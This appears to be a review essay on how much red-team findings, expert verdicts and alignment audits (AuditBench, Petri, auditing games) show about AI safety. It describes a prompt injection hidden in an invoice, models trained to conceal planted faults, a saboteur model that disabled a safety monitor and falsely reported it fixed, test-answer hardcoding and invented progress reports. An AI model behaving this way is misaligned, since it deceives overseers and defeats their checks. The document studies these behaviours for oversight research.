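A red team usually delivers a list of faults, with a record of what the testers did, how the model responded, how to reproduce each fault and how much damage it could cause. The imaginary company's specialists wrote such an entry for the payroll file that leaked because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. If someone else follows the same steps and the file leaks again, the claim that the assistant never leaks payroll data is false, however many earlier tests the assistant passed.

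The entry doesn't record how many real invoices contain hidden instructions or how often the assistant obeys them, so we can't estimate from it how often the leak would happen. The specialists kept trying until they found wording that worked, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

Even when developers count failures, readers may not be able to work out how often users would encounter them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 adversarial prompts, or about 1.2%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that were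 bad, which readers can't calculate from the card.

### What is it worth to find nothing?

Suppose a company is considering two hypotheses about a model. Under the riskier one, the model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. Under the safer one, the rate is 1 in 2,000. The company tries 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. If the prompts are independent, the chances of this clean result under the two hypotheses are

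$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{520} \approx 0.594 \qquad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{520} \approx 0.771$$

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. By Bayes' rule, the company should multiply its odds on the riskier hypothesis by this ratio. If it started at even odds, the 520 clean answers lower its probability for that hypothesis only from 50% to about 44%.

Suppose a red-team campaign would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would then find nothing in 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of one ninth. If the probability that the model is unsafe was 50% before the campaign, a null result lowers it to 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts on the benchmark to change the odds as much.

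In general, if $q_1$ is the chance that one trial finds harm in an unsafe model and $q_0$ is the chance that it finds harm in a safe one, then $n$ independent trials that find nothing multiply the odds by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

| Test | Chance of finding harm in the riskier model | Chance of finding harm in the safer model | A null result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
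| 520 prompts, rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 41% | 23% | 1.3 |
| 520 prompts, rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 99.5% | 93% | 14 |
| One campaign that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| One campaign that separates them badly | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| Three independent campaigns that separate them well | 99.9% | 27% | 729 |

When a red team can break almost any model, its successes and failures both provide little evidence about whether a model is safe, because each happens about as often with safe models as with unsafe ones. For example, if the team finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, finding harm raises the odds that a model is unsafe by only about 6%. An attack success rate can't reveal this problem, because it doesn't show how often the same team would have succeeded against a safe model.

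The second row shows that a benchmark can outperform a good campaign when harm is fairly common. At those rates, even one failure in 520 prompts would count in the model's favour. The company should expect about five failures if the model is the riskier one and between two and three if it is the safer one, so seeing only one multiplies the odds that it is the safer one by about seven.

Anyone can check this algebra, so readers don't have to take it on trust from Kaur, who works at the research arm of APIsec, a company that sells security testing, and might be expected to favour skilled testing over benchmarks. But Kaur chose the 90% and 10% to illustrate the formula, and for real red teams both rates are usually unknown.

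The comparison between the benchmark and the campaign is also uneven, because the benchmark has to distinguish two models whose harm rates differ only by a factor of two. Suppose a campaign amounts to many independent tries at the same kind of prompt. It would need about 2,300 tries to find harm in 90% of models with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The same number of tries would find harm in 68% of models with a rate of 1 in 2,000, so finding none would divide the odds that a model has the higher rate by about three instead of nine. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, finding no harm on the benchmark's 520 prompts would divide those odds by about 177. Much of the campaign's apparent advantage therefore comes from assuming that safe and unsafe models are easy to tell apart.

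Skilled attackers can still do better than this calculation implies, since they learn from each attempt and don't draw prompts at random. But if an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, the messages aren't independent and the whole campaign counts as one trial. To get three trials, the company would have to repeat the campaign twice with different people who hadn't seen the earlier notes.

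A company can estimate $q_1$ by giving its red team models with a known fault, as researchers do in auditing games. This estimate will be too high if the real model recognises the test and hides its fault while the practice models do not. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a company that starts with even odds that its model is unsafe should wait until those odds have fallen to 1 to 100. Kaur finds that this would take 92,097 clean prompts if an unsafe model causes harm on 1 in 10,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 20,000. Three independent red-team campaigns that found nothing would be more than enough if each had a 90% chance of reporting a problem in an unsafe model and a 10% chance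 in a safe one, but the company would need good reason to believe those rates.

### Instructions change the findings

A red team's chance of finding harm also depends on what its organisers tell it to do. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red teamers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One AI attacker then followed every version to attack five target models, and another AI model judged 20,812 usable results.

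Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm explicitly and 18.7% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as switching to a different target model (1.31).

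Red-teamers sometimes found fewer failures when their instructions were more specific. One well-guarded model failed 13.9% of the time when they were told to look for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they were told to look for a specific harm, such as step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin. A team told to look for the gravest failures may therefore report fewer successful attacks than a team told to look for anything harmful, even against the same model.

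These simulations used no human red teamers, and experienced people might depend less on their instructions. The results on examples and definitions are weaker than the others because those features came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The main patterns did reappear when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

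A developer might test its old model with testers whose instructions contain examples, and its new model with testers whose instructions don't. If the examples caused the difference that Feffer and colleagues found, the testers' success rate could fall by a third without any improvement in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, such as resistance to the same kind of attacker with the same resources. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity well. A larger sample would not help this developer, because the two rates would still measure success under different instructions.

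### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers also have to decide whether an attack has worked. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. Some were unsure whether a model that recites the lyrics of a pop song has violated copyright. One had trouble judging prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Another said that a model may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that would never work. A strict judge would count this as a successful attack because the model went along with the request, while a lenient one would consider whether the answer could help someone build a bomb.

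None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Many relied on AI judges or classifiers because they had too many responses to read, and one had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Red teaming done this way may have much the same weaknesses as an automated benchmark.

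Most participants were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and 19 studied single-message attacks. The interviews therefore show more about academic work on attack prompts than about specialists who spend two weeks with a complete product.

### Pressure to find nothing

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, most of them at companies or universities. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. In another, the testers' leaders ordered them to stop after they got into the system behind a weather forecasting product and found a weakness the defenders couldn't repair.

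Other organisations narrowed the search in advance. A tester of a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Even a thorough test of this kind can miss harms that involve none of those terms. One participant said that working closely with developers made red teamers less creative, because they looked for faults in places the developers had already considered.

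We can't tell from these interviews how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere, but we can use Kaur's formula to see how it would affect the evidence. Suppose a team would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, but managers suppress half of its findings of harm. Outsiders will then hear of harm in 45% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones. A report of no harm multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, instead of 0.11. A report of harm still multiplies them by nine. Pressure on a red team therefore weakens its reports of no harm much more than its reports of harm.

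Clean reports are also becoming weaker evidence as models change. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also report that in 2025, several companies added safeguards when they released new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a sensible response to inconclusive tests.

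None of these studies measured how often two expert teams find the same faults in the same model, which would be a more direct test of reliability. The overlap would also give a rough idea of what both teams had missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10 and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

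$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

The teams have found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy faults, and the method can't reveal a kind of fault that neither team could have found.

### METR's judgment of Anthropic's models

Experts also make overall judgments about whether a model is safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues, the METR reviewers, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026.

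Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Kaur's terms, those methods may have a low $q_1$, in which case failing to find serious misalignment is weak evidence that there is none.

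METR considered the risk low, but its review gives little support for the claim that Anthropic's alignment techniques work, because a badly aligned model may also pose little risk if it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As models become more capable, this reason for calling the risk low will disappear, whether or not alignment training has improved.

Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still considered the overall risk low, which is consistent with their reliance on the models' limited capabilities. A reader of the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and still can't check whether the reviewers interpreted the withheld examples correctly.

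METR described its first review as "relatively lightweight". It had much more access for its second, including to extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra access changed. In these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion while disputing an important part of its case, and a single pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden that disagreement.

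In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to making safety standards depend on opaque judgments. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Reviewers can partly answer the objection by disclosing which hidden evidence influenced them and in which direction, as Jurkovic and colleagues did about monitoring, but outsiders still have to trust the reviewers about what that evidence contained.

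### The case against expert judgment

Psychologists have good evidence that such trust is often misplaced. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The professionals could weigh the information however they liked, while the formulas combined a few facts by a fixed rule. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well.

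Later research supported Meehl. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16%. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced judges. One explanation is that a formula always treats the same facts the same way, while a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next. In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas that give every factor equal weight often outperform experts.

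An expert who declares a model safe after reading benchmark scores, a red-team report and an audit is doing much the same as Meehl's professionals. On this evidence, a developer should be wary of such verdicts and at least consider combining the findings by a fixed rule.

But Meehl was comparing ways of combining information, and a red team's main job is to find it. No formula applied to the imaginary company's refusal rates would have revealed that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in invoices. Meehl also recognised that a single unusual fact can justify overruling a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The payroll leak could be such a fact, because it might justify delaying a release however good the average score is.

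Researchers could also check the formulas in these studies against what happened later, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. Safety scores can't be checked this way, because nobody has a comparable record of many AI models' test results and the catastrophes those models did or didn't cause. Even weighting every measurement equally requires someone to know which measurements matter and whether a higher value is better. The research is therefore a reason to distrust experts' overall verdicts, but not to trust an average of benchmark scores more.

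In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right and that trustworthy intuition requires two conditions. The situation must offer regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually can't.

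Red teamers come close to meeting these conditions when they look for attacks. They can try something, see within seconds whether it worked, and repeat this thousands of times. Their knowledge may go out of date when developers release a new model, and more than half of the people Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed had less than a year's experience. Still, an experienced attacker's hunch about where to look next probably deserves some trust, and a bad hunch wastes little time because the attacker can test it at once.

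The outcome of a decision to release a model may take years to appear, and a dangerous model may do no visible harm because it never meets the situation in which it would misbehave. A reviewer who has approved ten models without a disaster therefore doesn't know whether the reasons for approving them were sound. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and who may not notice where their skill ends. A red teamer who is excellent at breaking models could easily overestimate their ability to judge whether one is safe.

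Reviewers could get better feedback by making predictions that someone can check within months. They might estimate the probability that another team will get past a company's monitoring, or that users will report a particular fault after release. A record of such predictions would show whose judgment is accurate and help reviewers improve. But it would mostly test their judgment about ordinary faults, and a reviewer who predicts those well could still be wrong about a rare catastrophe.

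## Can the methods used in alignment audits be tested?

Auditors can get much quicker feedback on their methods if somebody plants a fault in a model and checks whether they find it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault and usually also trains it to deny the fault. The auditors investigate the model for a fixed time, with no hint of what is wrong with it, and write down what they think the fault is. The first team then compares their answer with the fault it planted. After enough games, the teams can calculate a success rate for the auditors' method.

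Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first large game in 2025. Their model had a hidden goal of doing whatever the automated graders in feedback training would rate highly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams of auditors discovered it. Four teams give only a rough measure of how well the auditors' methods work, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) estimated that the model took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

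AI agents can play the same game any number of times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In 2025, Anthropic tested an agent that looks for faults by holding hundreds of conversations at once. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark by training one of 14 faults into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each fault in two ways, using either 3,000 sample conversations that display it or 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with it. The models often disclosed their faults when asked, so the team also trained them to hide them, using a milder method for some and a stricter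 one for others. Each combination of fault, planting method and secrecy training is a separate model, which makes 56 in total.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the fault, and another AI model checked whether any of them was right. The agent played 16 games against each model in each set-up, or 896 games per set-up and 11,648 in all.

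Three of the tools get a model to produce text it wouldn't produce as a chat assistant. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with words the agent chose. Each tool had a plain version and an assisted version, in which a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and the agent received all the results.

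| Extra tool | Games in which the agent found the fault |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering changes the network's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The agent found over a third fewer faults with it than with chat alone, even though it sounds ideal for auditing.

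The averages depend heavily on how the team planted the faults. The agent with assisted text completion succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents. Half of the models were trained this way, so the agent's overall success rate of 58% implies a rate of about 31% on the other half, which were trained on conversations. The tool may work so well on the first group because continuing raw text is similar to their training. The hardest models were the 14 trained on conversations and then given the stricter secrecy training. On those, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. If the team had planted every fault with documents, readers might have thought auditing was nearly solved.

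### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran them on fixed prompts and asked an AI model whether the results contained strong evidence of the fault. Some tools that did well on this test barely helped the agent, or even made it perform worse.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the games that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it tended to make the model begin with words the model would probably have used anyway. The assisted versions avoided this by generating varied prompts for the agent.

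Other tools led the agent away from methods that would have worked. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In games where it read summaries of earlier audits, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those games, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it had only chat.

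In some games the agent had good evidence and still missed the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can label, pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

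These failures may partly reflect a weak agent, and a better one might learn more from the same evidence. The choice of tools could also greatly affect whether the agent identified a particular fault. It identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 games with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 15 with assisted prefilling.

### What the success rate leaves out

AuditBench shows that researchers can score open-ended investigation. An audit of a real model may produce only descriptions and judgments, but researchers can still measure how often its methods succeed. A reviewer who excludes audits because they yield no numbers therefore leaves out qualitative evidence from methods that can be tested.

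The score has its own problems of validity, though. The agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. A developer who received ten suspicions about a new model, nine of them false, would have a lot of checking to do. Every model in the suite also has a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a harmless model. Calculating how strongly a clean report supports a model's safety requires both that rate and the rate at which the agent finds real faults, and AuditBench estimates only the second. An AI judge also decides which guesses count, and a vague guess such as "it is too agreeable" could pass or fail depending on how strict the judge is.

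An auditor gets no credit for finding a real fault that wasn't planted, and the suite turned out to contain one. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched the transcripts of their first round of games for behaviour they hadn't planted, they found that some models would finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stricter secrecy training, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

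Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of the network, while a fault that emerges over ordinary training could be spread more widely. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder secrecy training, and included those models in the published results. The scores may therefore slightly overstate how well the tools work.

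### Petri and the people who read its transcripts

The earlier audits whose summaries misled the agent came from Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' training methods. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences describing a situation or behaviour to explore, and an auditor model simulates everything in the scenario except the target, including the users and the results of the target's tool calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on several kinds of behaviour, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

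Petri's scores can change a lot even when the target stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible programming tasks. They tested four pairings of auditor and target, with about 20 audits for each pairing and condition. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average score on Petri's scale of 1 to 10 fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Both drops are larger than the drop Chen and colleagues' top-ranked method against deception achieved by training the target. In the other two pairings, the scores were already close to the minimum.

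Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark had the opposite effect, raising scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone raised scores nearly as much, presumably because the auditor could learn from it what sort of task would tempt the target to cheat. But the increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the behaviour differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

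As with red teaming, a comparison between an old and a new model must therefore use the same instructions and resources for both, and even then the size of the improvement may depend on the set-up. The behaviour scores from Slater and colleagues' three judge models agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

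In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own use of Petri in a game that included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it was fixed. Petri ran with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, and Bowman, who plays a similar part in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

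On its own, Petri exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its overall report didn't mention sabotage, and their average scores looked much like those of the harmless models. Yet the scores and summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, and Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. If 2,000 transcripts had an average score of 2, and blatant sabotage raised ten of them from 2 to 10, the average would rise by only 0.04. That is too little to notice when comparing averages, but the sabotage would be hard to miss in the ten highest-scoring transcripts.

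The harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, in ways other than sabotage. This made the audit harder because it made the sabotage harder to see in the averages. The game was otherwise easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did and Bowman knew that he was looking for sabotage. It was one game with one auditor, so it gives little idea of how often such audits succeed.

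Petri's averages may be weak evidence about serious faults for another reason. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had 15 models write the next reply in 10,000 WildChat conversations, and an AI judge flagged any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. That is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are about deception and escaping oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Models that behave well in everyday use may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's averages may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

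### Should researchers try to raise the score?

In August 2025, about six months before AuditBench appeared, Marks proposed using success in auditing games as a measure of progress for the whole field. Researchers who design network architectures agree that an improvement means better prediction for the same computing power. Alignment researchers have no such shared measure, and Marks blames this for much of the field's confusion. Newcomers don't know what to work on, people argue about which approaches are working without being able to check, and a few prominent figures end up setting the direction. For auditing, at least, he suggested defining the job as building tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models.

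Marks said researchers would first have to build many more good test models, and would have to keep replacing them as AI systems changed. He claimed only that the success rate was the right kind of number for measuring progress.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the idea was backwards. In his view, great advances come from new ways of describing a subject, which existing metrics can't measure. Nobody could have listed in advance the biological puzzles that Darwin's theory would solve, and if physicists after Galileo had chosen a metric to improve, they would have missed most of what came later. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and he thinks their uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in a confusing field. He argues that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

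Marks agreed that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" but said he was defending one particular metric, success in auditing games, rather than metrics in general. He said Ngo had given no reason to think it was a bad choice. He added that Ngo's historical examples are evidence against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric. Marks also thinks that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

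AuditBench gives both Ngo and Marks some support. Researchers had already thought of its 14 faults, so a new understanding of how misalignment arises might not raise the score at all, which is roughly what Ngo fears. But counting successes also led the team to discover that honesty steering did harm. Someone who read a few steered answers could easily have thought the tool was working, because the models were confessing. The paper, which Marks co-wrote, doesn't treat the overall score as the only result that matters, and it warns that tools that succeed on one kind of planted fault can fail on another.

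Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the proposal reasonable but doubted that the test models would resemble the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can learn a lot by questioning them cleverly, but he doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. The AuditBench results fit this concern, since the best tools work by getting models to reveal what they learned in training, and they stopped helping on the models that kept their secrets best. Greenblatt also suspected that a tool might help an AI agent by making up for its lack of persistence, but do little for a person who could try harder. The success of the assisted tools, which saved the agent from having to write prompts, is consistent with that.

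Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that most of the value lay in building good test models, and that researchers could usually judge a tool by trying it themselves. He expected a tool to succeed nearly always or almost never on a given model, so an improvement from 50% to 60% would matter much less than a tool that succeeds on a model where everyone had failed before. AuditBench mostly supports his expectation about success rates. For example, the agent rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic researchers without assisted user sampling, but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 games with it. Even when a tool's average success rate is intermediate, it may work nearly always on some models and never on others. AuditBench gives less support to the idea that researchers can judge a tool by trying it, because several tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't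 help the agent. Researchers who had only tried these tools themselves would have expected more from them.

### Faults that nobody planted

Marks himself said it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence on auditing came from planted faults, because researchers might develop methods that work only on those. As one remedy, he suggested auditing models that companies had already released and counting how many of the faults discovered by users the audits would have found. He gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

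OpenAI has done something close to this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders estimate how common each known kind is. After the release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the rates with the estimates. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

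In those four releases, the team knew of only one significant new fault in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found this fault when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. That is one success in one attempt, and a method that catches only 30% of new faults would also succeed 30% of the time. They also already knew about the fault when they ran the audit, and Marks warns that researchers who know the answer can unintentionally steer an audit towards it.

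For known faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts for the fault, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. This is direct evidence that scores on such prompts, a widely used safety measure, can be a poor guide to changes in real behaviour. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming no change. It did worst on the calculator fault, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, some of which it has since fixed.

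Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat. The method revealed the calculator fault in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were two to three years old. The forecasts were far less accurate for faults involving tool use or long tasks, which are seldom part of WildChat's conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts its audits from real sessions with AI agents. To check that the continuations are realistic, a judge model compares them with other real sessions. A third of those sessions contain misbehaviour, so that the judge can't identify an audit by misbehaviour alone.

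Auditors have also found unplanted faults in released models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that takes a written description of a type of failure, such as contradicting the user for no reason. It generates hundreds of prompts, scores the model's replies, and builds new prompts from the features of the prompts that best triggered the failure. SURF found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was wrong and then gave 13 as the correct answer. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, Murray and colleagues traced several such failures to accidental patterns in the data. Finding a cause is good evidence that a fault is real. But SURF can only look for types of failure that someone has described, and nobody can work out how many faults it missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.

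Sheahan (2026) needed no such description in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. AI judges read real conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and looked for anything the model had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the model promised to work in the background and invented progress reports for hours. On a test set labelled by human experts, newer judge models found more of the real problems than older ones. However, the method works only after release and depends on users reacting to the fault.

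None of these studies can show how well auditors would find a fault that is both rare and catastrophic. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure. To practise finding such faults, auditors still need someone to plant them.

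## How have reviews of alignment methods handled evidence that is hard to score?

A red-team report or an audit can affect a review's conclusions only if the reviewers find it, their rules allow it and they can judge how far to trust it. Five recent reviews handled such evidence differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked which risks safety researchers study and what remedies they propose. *EvalSafetyGap* examined how well benchmark and safety scores represent what they are meant to measure. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at safety training in languages with little training text, such as Hausa. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed ways of specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents. Bengio and colleagues covered the abilities and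 risks of general-purpose AI, and how people can manage the risks.

| Review | Sources searched | What it admitted | Size | How it judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science and Scopus to November 2023, plus a citation search from 11 influential papers | Mainly peer-reviewed papers with a safety motive and results of general use | 383 papers | Relied on peer review |
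| *EvalSafetyGap* | Eleven databases and indexes, to June 2026 | Studies in English with enough detail about their methods | 373 studies | High, moderate or low confidence |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex | Empirical studies that went beyond English | 50 papers | No appraisal described |
| Dantas and colleagues | Six databases, in May 2026 | Any type of study, including preprints | 38 studies | Risk of bias per study, certainty per claim |
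| Bengio and colleagues | No search strategy given | Evidence published before December 2025 | Over 1,200 references | Review by experts |

None of the five reviews excluded evidence for being qualitative. *EvalSafetyGap* and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review restricted their main evidence by publication type, which left out company reports, where many red-team findings and audits appear. Dantas and colleagues would have accepted such reports but didn't search for them. Lemofouet and colleagues used some qualitative evidence without formally grading it, as did Bengio and colleagues.

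### Rules about the type of publication

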